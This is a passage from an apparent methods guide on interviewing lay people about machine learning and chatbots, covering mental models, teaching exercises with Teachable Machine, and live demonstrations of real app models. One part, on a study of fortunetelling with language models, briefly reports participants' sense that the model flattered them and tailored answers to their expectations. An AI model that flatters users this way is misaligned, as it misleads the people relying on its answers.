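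The researchers had found that one of Instagram's models ran as soon as a user selected a photo for a Reel, a short video post, even if the user never posted it. Opening a photo is the closest of the four moments to this. Eleven of the 21 participants chose it, but ten of those eleven chose all four moments. West and colleagues report that these ten thought analysis was unlikely when a photo was opened. One of them, P3, was unsure about that moment and supposed that the apps were "probably applying at all spots". Choosing every moment can be a sign of general suspicion rather than knowledge. To distinguish suspicion from knowledge, an interviewer could ask how sure the participant is about each moment, and add one at which analysis is very unlikely, such as turning the volume down.

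The reasons revealed more than the choices. P7 ruled out the first stage because the photo was still on his device, so the company would not yet have received anything from him. He seems to have assumed that the company analyzes photos on its own computers. If the researchers had recorded only his choices, they would have missed this assumption, which was wrong for the model they had found.

The task followed the lesson, so these answers are not a clean baseline. Participants had just trained a model that used a camera to detect whether they were in the frame, which may have made it easier to imagine Instagram analysing a photo before anyone posts it. Their beliefs about why the apps analyse images are also not a clean baseline. Fifteen thought the purpose was to infer more about the user, but they answered during the lesson. The researchers could have gone through the four moments before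 the lesson to get a baseline, then repeated the task afterwards.

### Prediction and explanation

Asking people to predict what a system will do tests their mental model, but it does not show whether they can explain it. In the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues, participants practised with feedback before the test. They also described how they thought their algorithm ranked posts, and two researchers scored each description from 0 (no real match with the algorithm) to 3 (a complete match).

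Participants whose description completely matched the algorithm predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, so those who had found the right rule could nearly always apply it. But people could also predict well without it. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants (11%) gave a description that scored 2 or 3. About 100 others (8%) got at least 80% of their predictions right with a description that scored lower. One woman predicted that the post with fewer words would rank higher and was right 87% of the time. The algorithm she was predicting ignored length and ranked posts by a formula combining likes, reposts and views.

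A wrong rule can predict well if it usually gives the same answer as the right one. When Popowski and colleagues compared ranking by likes with ranking by reposts, the two agreed on every pair of posts they checked. An interviewer therefore learns most from cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions. Marta, the invented bookkeeper who thinks her chatbot copies stored letters, predicts its ordinary reminders well. The interviewer could ask her what the chatbot would write if she requested a reminder for a customer who owes money for a pink submarine. If it copies stored letters, it should have nothing suitable to copy. If Marta still expects a good letter, the interviewer can probe further to find out whether she predicts without relying on her theory or the theory is more flexible than it sounded.

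People also tend to base their explanations on what is easy to see. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% believed that it used them. In the West study, every participant thought that social media apps learn about users from what they do in the app, such as liking and following. That belief is largely correct, but participants might have said so even if it weren't, because likes are visible on the screen, unlike image analysis.

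The experiment was limited to political posts and algorithms that never changed, and participants had about twenty minutes. People get to know a real app over months, while its algorithm changes.

### Where people's accounts of themselves go wrong

People tend to overrate how well they understand mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts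 such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

An interviewer can run a short test for the illusion of explanatory depth by asking participants to rate their understanding of a system, explain step by step how it works, and then rate their understanding again. It is best to collect all the first ratings before asking for any explanations, because Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion for unrelated things. A participant who has just struggled to explain a chatbot may therefore rate her understanding of face filters lower than she would have beforehand.

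Keil himself defends lay understanding in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010). He agrees that it is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but suggests that scientists may not be so different, and that science succeeds partly because they learn to draw on what others understand. By that standard, a participant who cannot explain a chatbot but knows when to check its answers, and with whom, understands something useful, so the interviewer should also ask how participants check answers.

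People also give opinions on things that do not exist. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which they had invented, should be repealed. One third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to a short news item, the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). When the researchers first offered people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion, the share fell to around one in ten.

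In a chatbot study, the interviewer could mix one invented setting, such as "reply balancing", with two real ones and ask which the participant has heard of. If someone claims to know the invented setting, asking "What do you think it does?" will show how they fill a gap in their knowledge. Their claim is also a reason for some caution about their account of the real settings. The researchers need to check that no product uses the invented name, and tell participants before they leave that the setting was made up.

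Defenders of surveys reply that such answers are not random. *Fictitious issues revisited* concludes that respondents try to work out what the question probably means and answer on that basis, guided by party loyalty and current political debate. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, particularly when they were asked about their interest first. An interviewer who opens with "How interested are you in AI?" may similarly make people feel they should have an opinion on everything that follows.

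People can also be wrong about the causes of their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

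Researchers can test for this in an interview about chatbots by printing two replies to the same question side by side, asking "Which would you rely on, and why?", and swapping left and right from one participant to the next. If people mostly choose the reply on the right, regardless of which reply is there, the reasons they give cannot fully explain their choices. With twenty participants, the test would probably detect only a position effect about as strong as the one in the stocking experiment.

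In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can reliably report what they are attending to at the time, and go wrong mainly when researchers ask about causes they never attended to. This is why researchers have participants think aloud while they use a live model. For the same reason, "What did you notice?" is a better baseline question than "Why did you think that?" Still, even a mistaken reason can be worth recording. A participant who says she trusted a reply because it listed sources may be wrong about what swayed her, but she has revealed that she thinks sources make a reply reliable.

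### A short guide for asking about chatbots

The guide below moves from open questions to more pointed ones and introduces the invented setting late, in case a participant notices that it is invented and becomes suspicious. It omits the two printed replies because reading them would show participants what chatbots write. The sixth question uses a poem to distinguish people who think a chatbot looks up its answers from those who think it composes them.

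| Question | Probe |
|---|---|
| 1. When you hear the word "chatbot", what comes to mind? | Where have you come across that? |
| 2. Tell me about the last time you used one, or watched someone use one. | What did you or they type, and what came back? |
| 3. What do chatbots do well? | Have you seen one do that, or heard about it? |
| 4. What can't they do? | Is it unable to do that, or does the company prevent it? |
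| 5. From 1 to 7, how well do you understand what happens between sending a message and seeing the reply? Now talk me through it. | What happens just before that? What number would you give yourself now? |
| 6. Suppose you ask for a poem about your street and your neighbour's cat. What will you get? | Where would the lines come from? |
| 7. Which of these settings have you heard of, if any: memory, web search, reply balancing? | What do you take that one to do? |
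| 8. How would you explain to a friend what a chatbot is? | What would you tell them not to use it for? |

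## Teaching participants about machine learning during the interview

After the baseline questions, an interviewer often wants to ask about things the participant has never heard of. Someone who doesn't know that an app can estimate her age from a photo can't say much about whether it should. West and colleagues found that participants rarely mentioned models that analyse images until they saw one. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), a study for the Royal Society, found that most participants did not know the term "machine learning" and found the idea easier to discuss through real examples. Researchers can teach participants what they need to know with a learning intervention, a short lesson or exercise about machine learning during the study.

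The drawback is that what participants say afterwards comes partly from the lesson. If a participant trains a model on examples and says ten minutes later that machine learning means "training on examples", the researcher can conclude only that the participant paid attention. The influence can be harder to spot. In the West study, for example, the fifteen participants who thought that apps analyse images to learn more about users said so during the lesson. West and colleagues report this among participants' initial perceptions, but some people may have been forming an opinion for the first time, with a camera-based classifier in front of them.

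Teaching participants about machine learning makes sense when the researcher wants to know what they would think if they knew more, or when they would not understand a later part of the interview without it. It is unnecessary if the researcher only wants to know what they currently believe.

### Training a classifier in a few minutes

West and colleagues taught with Teachable Machine, a Google website where people can train a small classifier without programming. Each participant trained a model to tell whether they were in the camera's frame. On the website, this takes four steps:

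1. Name the categories, such as "in frame" and "not in frame".
2. Record webcam photos for each category, first sitting in front of the camera and then out of view.
3. Press a button to train the model.
4. Watch the two scores change while the camera runs.

A few dozen photos are enough because the site starts from a model that its developers have already trained on a large collection of pictures. Unless the interviewer mentions this, participants may conclude that a few dozen photos are all that any model needs.

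The interviewer also gave participants props for testing the model. Suppose a participant leaves her chair and puts a large teddy bear in it. The model has only two categories, so it might give "in frame" a score of 0.8. It seems to be responding to a large object in the middle of the picture rather than to a person. She can then add photos of the bear to "not in frame", retrain the model and see whether the score drops, which would teach her more than a model that worked perfectly from the start.

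After the model was trained, the interviewer again asked participants how they understood machine learning, and they could now refer to the exercise. The paper does not compare these answers with the earlier ones, so readers cannot tell how much participants learned. One reaction the researchers coded was interest in the model's ability to detect "no person". A participant who is impressed by this may not have realised that "not in frame" is just the label on her photos of an empty room.

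### Why a person gave the lesson

West and colleagues taught participants themselves because they wanted to avoid misconceptions that earlier research had found among people using such tools. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 100 online workers trained a model on their phones without a teacher. Only one reported extensive knowledge of machine learning. Each worker chose three similar objects, such as three jars of spice, and took 30 photos of each. They tested the model with 15 more photos, then trained and tested it a second time. The researchers asked for a model that would recognise the objects "anywhere, anytime, for anyone".

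Most participants understood that they needed to vary their photos, but 23 of the 100 did not vary theirs at all in the first round. Five of those 23 explained that the photos should look alike. A model trained only on photos of a jar from the front on a kitchen counter may fail when the jar is on its side in a cupboard, even though consistency sounds like good teaching. Other participants overestimated what the model could understand. Four photographed the contents as well as the container, as if the model could connect a heap of cinnamon with a jar of it. Others assumed that it would read the labels. Hong's classifier did not, but many of today's chatbots can read text in a photo, so an interviewer who hears this assumption needs to ask which system the participant has in mind.

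Participants also tested their models too narrowly, and thirty did not vary their test photos at all. When asked what they would do differently, 22 said they would change nothing. Their models averaged 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only on photos they had taken themselves. Across all participants, the average was 0.75 in both rounds, even though Hong and colleagues had offered a $3 bonus for improvement. *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021) lists a related misconception from earlier research with adults, who often treat accuracy as the only measure of a model's quality.

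Hong and colleagues had no group with a human teacher, so their findings don't prove that one helps. But interviewers can learn from them what to watch for. If a participant records thirty identical photos of herself, the interviewer can ask what will happen when she takes off her glasses. If the participant tests the model only by sitting in the same chair, the interviewer can hand her a prop. On a website where people work alone, nobody would point out either mistake. However, a helpful interviewer may explain something and later record it as the participant's own understanding.

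### How much people learn from other kinds of lesson

How successful a lesson appears depends heavily on how researchers check it. Kawabe, Nakao and colleagues (2023) used one of the easier checks, a short quiz, in *Technical Understanding from IML Hands-on Experience*. Over two days at a Japanese science museum, visitors built models that sorted sounds into categories of their choice. Most visitors came in groups and worked with little instruction, recording sounds from online videos. One person per group then took the quiz. Of these 63 people, 84% correctly said what a model needs in order to learn sounds, 73% knew a way to improve it, and 68% could explain how the program arranged sounds on a map.

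These scores are limited evidence of learning because there was no quiz beforehand, and "record sounds", which a member of staff had demonstrated at the entrance, counted as a correct answer to the first question. People who had never studied or developed AI did better on all three questions than people who had, and one cluster of participants who did relatively little with the program scored highest. Kawabe and colleagues concede that people who answered correctly might not be able to apply the knowledge.

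Some visitors' projects are better evidence. One group wanted a camera that would photograph fireworks only when no people or cars were in the way. They also gave the model other sounds, so that it would not take a picture when someone passed by. Another group, which wanted to detect trains at a level crossing, recorded silence as a separate category. Both groups seem to have understood that a model also needs examples of what it should ignore, which the quiz did not ask about.

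In *Opening the Black Box*, Suresh and Lao asked 47 volunteers the same questions before and after showing them a ten-minute video about the stages of building a machine learning product. The video used the example of an app that judges from a photo whether a friend is sad. At least 48 hours after watching it, the volunteers again explained machine learning as they would to a friend. Among the 11 who knew least at the start, only one mentioned data before the video, and seven did afterwards. Their explanations also improved by about half a point on a three-point scale.

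One volunteer's explanation of machine learning went from "I'm not sure" to "analyzing data to make more accurate descriptions of societal processes". Suresh and Lao scored this as partial understanding, which seems generous because it would also describe a census. The 11 volunteers became more confident about explaining machine learning to a non-technical person (from 1.5 to 2.4 out of 5) and somewhat more inclined to call it dangerous (from 2.0 to 2.6). The video covers possible harms at nearly every stage, so it may also have taught them that machine learning is dangerous. The study had no group that skipped the video, so we can't tell how many people looked up machine learning after failing to explain it the first time.

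The most demanding check is in *What are they not telling me?* (Cinca, Costanza and colleagues, 2025). Twenty volunteers with no hands-on experience of machine learning worked through a tutorial at home that was designed to take two hours. They first learned to classify 150 flowers by the size of their petals and sepals, using four methods. They then built a model to recognise shapes, such as triangles and circles, from 10,000 simulated hand gestures. In an interview of about an hour, they were given an unfamiliar data set from a bike-sharing scheme and described aloud how they would build a model for it.

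Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the tutorial and could explain how they would build their own models. Five got stuck on the concepts, and two had technical problems. In the exercises, everyone who answered could say why it is useful to keep some data aside for testing. But answers about k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new flower the label most common among the flowers most similar to it, earned only 47% of the possible marks. Some participants also came away believing that models are less biased than people.

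Three participants questioned whether they needed to understand the methods, since trying each one took only a click. That is reasonable for someone who wants a working model, but it means researchers cannot treat a working model as proof of understanding. The results probably also overstate how well the tutorial works. All 20 participants had a degree, nine had a doctorate, and they took part without pay because they wanted to learn the subject. If a quarter of them could not manage the lesson, it would be far too long and difficult for most interviews with lay people.

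### Teaching through uses instead of mechanisms

In 2016, years before chatbots became widely used, Ipsos MORI surveyed 978 people across the UK in their homes for the Royal Society. It then held weekend-long workshops in Birmingham and London and evening focus groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. Organisers introduced machine learning through case studies in areas such as health, social care, marketing, transport, crime and art.

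Participants were generally not interested in the technical details. They wanted to know who was behind an application, who would benefit, whether a machine was necessary, and how serious the consequences would be if it decided by itself. For example, they liked the idea of diagnoses based on more data than a doctor could consider, but still wanted human doctors involved. Few would have raised these points if asked "What is machine learning?"

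Participants had much more to say about uses because the case studies were about uses, so their focus doesn't show that the public is uninterested in how machine learning works. Ipsos MORI itself suggests that the format limited the discussion. Participants found it hard to talk about ethics and regulation, partly because they had concentrated on whether particular applications were acceptable, not on how the technology works. A workshop that began with training a classifier might have led to more questions about where the training examples come from and fewer about whether care homes should use robots.

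### How the framing of a lesson changes answers

Lessons that contain the same facts can still leave people with different beliefs. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this in November 2024 with 470 US adults who had no specialist knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned participants to watch no video or one of three videos, which presented large language models as machines, tools or companions. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and only one section differed between them. The narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data were the same. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

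People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference was about half a point for emotional and cognitive capacities and almost zero for physical ones such as tiredness. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change these ratings, but people who saw the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who saw the companion video (4.8 compared with 4.3). Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people and ten of the capacities, and again found higher ratings after the companion video.

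The change was modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale, and it appeared right after the video. Some participants may also have responded to demand characteristics, which are cues that suggest what answers the researchers want. However, simple repetition of the video cannot explain the result, because the difference remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities, out of 40, that the companion video mentioned. Participants had apparently drawn their own conclusions from the framing.

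Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings, from 4.5 without a video to just under 5, so an interviewer cannot take a participant's increased confidence as a sign that the lesson worked.

Behaviour changed much less than beliefs. In the 2025 experiment, participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot. They agreed with its replies about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen, except that people who had seen the machine video were less inclined to follow replies that contradicted themselves. Using the replies also seemed to weaken the effect of the companion video. People who rated the models' cognitive capacities after the task gave lower ratings than those who had only watched the video (5.4 against 5.8). In an interview, it may therefore matter whether participants answer questions about their beliefs before or after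 they try out a system.

In a lesson with Teachable Machine, small choices of words can suggest that the classifier has a mind. When someone moves out of view, it is natural to say "It thinks you've left", but "The score for 'not in frame' went up" is more accurate, though clumsier. Popular teaching material can be worse. Suresh and Lao criticise a YouTube video with about 600,000 views that describes a driving program as learning "human-like road rage".

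### What a classifier lesson leaves out about chatbots

Participants who train a classifier learn that a model depends on its training examples. This is also true of chatbots, but participants who apply the rest of the lesson to chatbots will misunderstand them in several ways.

In Teachable Machine, the participant gives the model photos and presses a button, and the model changes. The mistake she is most likely to make is to assume that a chatbot changes in the same way each time she types something. Her message affects the reply because the model takes the conversation so far as input, but the adjustable numbers inside the model usually stay the same. The company may use her conversations to train a later model, and some chatbots save notes about their users, but neither is the same as pressing "train". Kawabe and colleagues point out that giving a model instructions differs fundamentally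 from training it, and that novices would need a different kind of interface to learn about it.

The lesson also gives a misleading picture of mistakes. The participant can tell when the in-frame model is wrong because she can see that she is sitting in front of the camera, but nothing on the screen shows her when a chatbot has invented a court case. Most of a chatbot's training consists of predicting the next piece of existing text, which doesn't require anyone to write labels. But because the participant chose both labels herself, she may think that somebody labelled every sentence the chatbot learned from as true or false.

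An interviewer asking about chatbots could add a short exercise on paper. She shows the participant the words "Please pay the outstanding amount by" and asks for five ways to continue. Most will probably be dates. The interviewer then explains that a language model also scores possible continuations, and asks where the date would come from if nobody had supplied one. Marta, the invented bookkeeper, believes her chatbot copies made-up due dates from other customers' letters. The exercise would give her another explanation to consider. It would leave out a lot, including the further training that makes a model answer questions instead of continuing them, and the web searches that many chatbots now run before they reply.

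### Separating the lesson from the participant's own beliefs

The simplest safeguard is to collect baseline answers before the lesson and repeat at least one question afterwards in the same words. If the interviewer asks "What is machine learning?" before the lesson and "So how do these models learn?" after it, the second question already contains part of the answer. West and colleagues asked questions both before and after their lesson, so they could have reported how each person's explanation changed.

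A fixed script keeps the lesson similar for everyone. It needs to include the examples, the props, and answers to questions that participants are likely to ask, such as "Does it keep my photos?" The interviewer will still have to improvise sometimes, and the recording will show where she did. Publishing the script lets readers check whether a phrase that several participants used came from the interviewer. A video would be more uniform, but it cannot respond when a participant takes thirty identical photos.

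The interviewer can check what a participant has understood by asking her to explain the lesson as if to someone who was not in the room. "It learns from data" is easy to repeat without understanding, so the interviewer should follow it with a question such as "What did it have after you pressed the button that it didn't have before?" The interviewer can also pose a new problem, which is harder to answer from memory. For example, a farmer photographs all his ripe tomatoes in sunshine and all his unripe ones in the shade, then trains a model to tell them apart. Asked what might go wrong, someone who has understood the lesson may suggest that the model will sort the tomatoes by the light. Cinca's bike-sharing data served the same purpose, but a problem for lay people should not require them to read a spreadsheet.

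Some people would solve the tomato problem without any lesson, so an untaught comparison group is useful. Researchers can assign participants at random and teach the comparison group after the last question, so that nobody leaves without an explanation. The two groups should also spend about the same time talking before the comparison. In the 2024 framing experiment, people who saw a video took a median of 14 minutes to complete the whole survey, while those who saw none took 6.5, so comparing the three videos with each other is fairer than comparing them with no video.

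With about twenty participants, such a comparison can detect only large effects. If two of ten untaught people solve the tomato problem, at least eight of ten taught people would have to solve it for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups. A researcher who cannot recruit more people can still use the untaught group's answers to see which ideas come up without teaching. If three untaught people say that a model "looks for patterns", the same phrase from a taught participant is weak evidence that they learned it from the lesson.

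## Showing participants a working model

The Teachable Machine lesson shows participants how a classifier learns, but the model is a toy they built themselves. To see how participants react to something closer to the systems in their lives, researchers can add a live demonstration, running a working model in front of them, often on their own data.

If an app that estimates people's ages from the camera shows a 43-year-old woman an estimate of 51, she can object, laugh, or take off her glasses to see whether the number changes. The interviewer can ask about her reaction while she is having it, which is when people report most reliably, according to Ericsson and Simon. If the interviewer only described the app, most participants would probably find the description believable and have little to add.

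### Two earlier demonstrations

*I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, about output that concerned their friends. The sessions ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space, a website about social research. The interviewer first asked whether a public post by an invented friend, Sarah, would appear in the participant's feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out. They thought they missed posts because they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

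The interviewer then opened FeedVis, an application the team had built to show what the feed algorithm had hidden. The right-hand column contained the posts Facebook had put in the participant's feed over the past week or less. The left-hand column contained everything the participant's friends had posted in that time, with the hidden posts on a white background. Another view sorted friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed.

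Many of those who had not known about the filter were astonished by the length of the left-hand column. Eleven also found that they had misjudged people. Some had assumed that a silent friend never posted, had left Facebook, or did not feel close enough to share things with them. People would be unlikely to discover this from the sentence "Facebook filters your feed". Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry about particular missing posts, including some who had already known about the filter.

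The anger often faded as participants scrolled and saw that many hidden posts were birthday wishes and comments between other people, and 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filter. An interviewer who had stopped after the first few minutes of these one- to three-hour sessions would have recorded mainly outrage. When participants could reassign ten shown and ten hidden posts, they moved only 17% on average, but when they sorted friends into "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown, they moved 43%. The same algorithm therefore looked much worse when participants reviewed friends than when they reviewed posts.

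*Biometric Mirror* (Wouters, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) used participants' own faces in the demonstration. For 50 days, a large screen in a public space at the University of Melbourne displayed an invitation for passers-by to find out what computers know about them. Those who raised a hand to consent had their photo taken. The screen then listed their age, gender, ethnicity and eleven other attributes, such as attractiveness, aggressiveness and emotional stability, and prompted them to imagine a consequence, such as the police monitoring someone with a high score for aggressiveness. The system logged 798 interactions, and the researchers interviewed 40 people afterwards for about six minutes each.

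The team trained the model on strangers' impressions of 2,222 face photos, because they wanted people to question systems of this kind. Its predictions were close to random. One man stopped believing the model when it gave him a low score for responsibility, because he had been a carer for his disabled brother. Another participant thought the results must be right because they believed computers are better than people at such judgements. A third began to wonder whether they were an introvert after all. A survey question about whether AI is accurate would be unlikely to show that someone might change how they see themselves to fit a nearly random score.

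Most people treated the display as a game, and two thirds of the interactions involved groups. Someone who laughs at a low attractiveness score in front of friends may still mind it.

### The models from TikTok and Instagram

West and colleagues demonstrated two models they had taken from TikTok and Instagram. The interviewer showed each model on their own face before participants tried it, starting with TikTok's. For every camera frame, this model estimated an age and produced a number labelled "boy_prob", which was close to 1 for a face it classified as male and close to 0 for female. It ran whenever the camera was open in the app, even if the user had not chosen a filter or started recording. Instagram's model ran once the user selected a photo, and it scored more than 500 concepts, which the screen listed from highest to lowest score.

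The interviewer asked participants whether each model met their expectations, whether they were comfortable with it, and whether they would have liked to know about it before using the app. The speed surprised even those who had assumed that the apps analysed their images. P10 noted that TikTok's model took only about a second. Some participants found the speed invasive because they could not tell when the analysis was happening. They had apparently expected to notice when AI was running, and few people would think to mention that belief in answer to a general question.

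Participants objected to TikTok's model mainly because it analysed them before they had recorded or posted anything, which P13 called "creepy". P8 had thought that the camera "just looked at you", and P1 remembered using the phone in the shower. Instagram's model seemed more consensual because the user had to pick a photo first, but 19 of the 21 participants found its output random. P12 asked why Instagram had chosen these 500 categories when there are more than 500 things in the world. Eight participants could think of uses for the scores, while eleven couldn't make sense of them. P7 and P10 disliked the labels that hinted at where a photo was taken, but P18 thought that mistakes about general concepts would do less harm than mistakes about a person.

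Some of the apparent randomness may have come from the display. A score near zero means that the model did not find the concept in the photo, but the word still appears on the list. P13 complained about words that did not apply at all, and pointed out that she was not at a beach. If "beach" had a score of 0.02, the model was right. An interviewer could check this by asking participants what the number beside a word means, or by showing half of them only the ten highest scores. Instagram's users never see this list, so the participants' confusion about it is partly a reaction to how the researchers presented a real model.

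### Order, purpose and realism

Because TikTok always came first, the study cannot separate the effect of the app from the effect of the order. By the time participants saw Instagram's model, they already knew that an app could analyse their faces within a second. TikTok's model may have shocked them partly because it was the first they saw, and Instagram's 500 labels may have looked stranger after TikTok's two numbers. The order could also have affected which model people preferred (ten chose TikTok's and seven Instagram's).

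There is other evidence that early impressions last. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes earlier work by the same team in which good and bad first impressions affected how much people relied on a system and how they thought it worked. West and colleagues could have started with Instagram for every second participant without extra work. If people who saw TikTok's model second still called it creepy, the order would be a less likely explanation for their reaction. Alternating the models would still not show what people were reacting to, because the two differ in when they run, what they estimate and how much they display.

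The interviewer also told participants that the researchers did not know what the outputs were for or where they went. This was true, and guessing would have suggested explanations to participants. Many still assumed the motive was profit. P11 reasoned that if the apps look for these things, there must be money in it. West and colleagues list the profit motive among participants' initial assumptions and count thirteen people who held it, so the demonstration probably did not create it. Participants seem to have fitted the new outputs into a theory they already had. The interviews are good evidence of what participants believed, but not of why TikTok estimates ages.

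One extra fact could change a participant's reaction. P20 was angry that the app analysed his face without his consent, but found it "a little less malicious" once he understood that the phone did the processing. Of the eleven people whose views on this the paper reports, five said local processing would change their attitude and six said it would not. P4 would not have believed the companies anyway. To study such changes more systematically, a researcher could first record participants' reactions without telling them the model's purpose, then ask how their reactions would change if the model checked users' ages, positioned face filters or chose adverts.

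Authentic models made it harder for participants to dismiss the demonstration as something that companies might do one day. However, the researchers could not fully explain or alter the models, for example by removing the gender estimate to see whether people still found TikTok creepy. A mock-up is easier to explain and alter. Wouters and colleagues knew exactly which photos their model had learned from, and could choose the attributes and reword "emotional instability" as "emotional stability". But a participant who objects to a mock-up may be objecting to something that no company would build. If the budget allows both, researchers can show the authentic model first, then a mock-up with one change, such as a light that comes on whenever the system analyses the camera image.

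### Demonstrating a chatbot

A chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt because it picks each fragment partly by chance. This can ruin a demonstration that depends on a particular answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed questions with a language model whose answers the researchers had tested beforehand. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the correct answer even though the model had been wrong in the test. In 20 of these, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, either because of how the participant worded the prompt or by chance, so those 20 are not evidence that people can see through a chatbot's mistakes.

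Suppose the interviewer asks Marta, the invented bookkeeper, what her chatbot will do if she forgets to give a due date. She predicts it will make one up, but in the live run it asks her for the date. Her prediction may still be right about most runs, so marking it wrong after one run would be unfair.

The interviewer also has to decide who chooses the prompt. If everyone uses the same one, differences between their reactions are easier to interpret, but a shared prompt, such as a request for a poem about autumn, may not matter to any of them. Participants who write their own prompts show how they talk to a chatbot and care more about the reply, but each of them sees a different demonstration. One may ask for a recipe and get a good one, while another asks about her pension and gets an answer that neither she nor the interviewer can check.

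For *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used language models to tell their fortunes. The first part of each one-hour online interview covered what participants had asked in the past, how they had worded it, and whether they had later checked the prediction. In the second part, participants chose a topic that mattered to them at the time, such as a job change, and consulted a model about it while thinking aloud. The researchers offered example prompts from social media.

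Asking participants about past experiences and having them try a working model make up for each other's weaknesses. People are likely to remember predictions that came true, but in a trial the interviewer also sees the wrong ones. P18, for example, noticed that the model had miscalculated her age and thought it foolish. But a single trial cannot show habits, such as P11's practice of consulting a model before making decisions, or past events, such as P9 putting off resigning after a model advised her to stay.

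Participants also rated their confidence in an outcome, or their likelihood of taking a step, from 0 to 100 before and after the trial. Of the 17 who rated an outcome, such as whether a paper would be accepted, 11 gave a higher rating afterwards, one gave a lower rating and five did not change theirs. The average change, up or down, was 9.53 points across all 17 and 13.5 points among the 12 whose ratings changed. The paper mistakenly gives 9.53 as the average for those 12.

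Most ratings moved upwards, which would fit with a model that flatters its users. Seventeen participants said that the model tailored its answers to their expectations. However, the interview guide included a direct question about whether it was "deliberately saying nice things", so fewer might have raised this unprompted. Topics and prompts also varied, so the study cannot separate the effect of flattery on the ratings from the effect of spending time thinking about a hopeful outcome.

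Recorded replies are better than live runs for comparing participants, because everyone sees the same output. The researcher can run a prompt ten times and pick a typical reply. However, participants cannot ask follow-up questions, and they may suspect that the researcher picked an unusually good or bad example. A live run is better when the output is about the participant. The researcher can also run a prompt live and then show three recorded replies to the same prompt. A participant who believes that chatbots look up stored answers would then have to explain why the answers differ.

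### What people infer from one success or failure

A demonstration covers a few tasks, but participants may draw conclusions about many more. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such cases across 79 kinds of task.

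People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. They generalised when the questions seemed related, which can mislead them. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who concludes that it is good at maths will trust it with problems it cannot solve. A weaker model that can do only arithmetic might serve this person better, because its limits are easier to guess. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models in the study served people less well than smaller ones, because short interactions left people overconfident about them.

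People's broader impressions of an AI also carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI, whose outputs were scripted to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next, before seeing how it did there. Within a task, they revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would require. An interviewer who starts by showing the model writing an impressive letter may therefore get more optimistic predictions about everything that follows, and one later failure may not fully correct them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models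 of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

The effect of one bad mistake is less clear. Earlier research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people revised their beliefs in 10.7% of cases when the advice on the previous task had contradicted something they were almost certain of, and in 22% of cases otherwise. But people who seldom revised their beliefs anyway received such advice more often. Once the researchers accounted for this and other differences, the gap fell to less than one percentage point, which could be chance.

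A single run is weak evidence of how a chatbot usually answers. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the interviewer runs it once for each of 20 participants, about four of them will see it fail. Those four may leave with different beliefs from the other sixteen, although all 20 saw the same model. Even five correct answers in a row would be weak evidence of reliability, since a chatbot that is right 80% of the time will get five in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

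### A protocol for chatbot demonstrations

Four short tasks fit into about twenty minutes and give participants a more balanced picture than one:

- **Letter:** a polite complaint about a late delivery, which most people can judge for themselves.
- **Missing fact:** a payment reminder with no due date, to see whether the chatbot asks for the date or invents one.
- **Known failure:** a question that the model got wrong in most test runs, with the correct answer on a card.
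- **Own question:** something the participant would like to ask.

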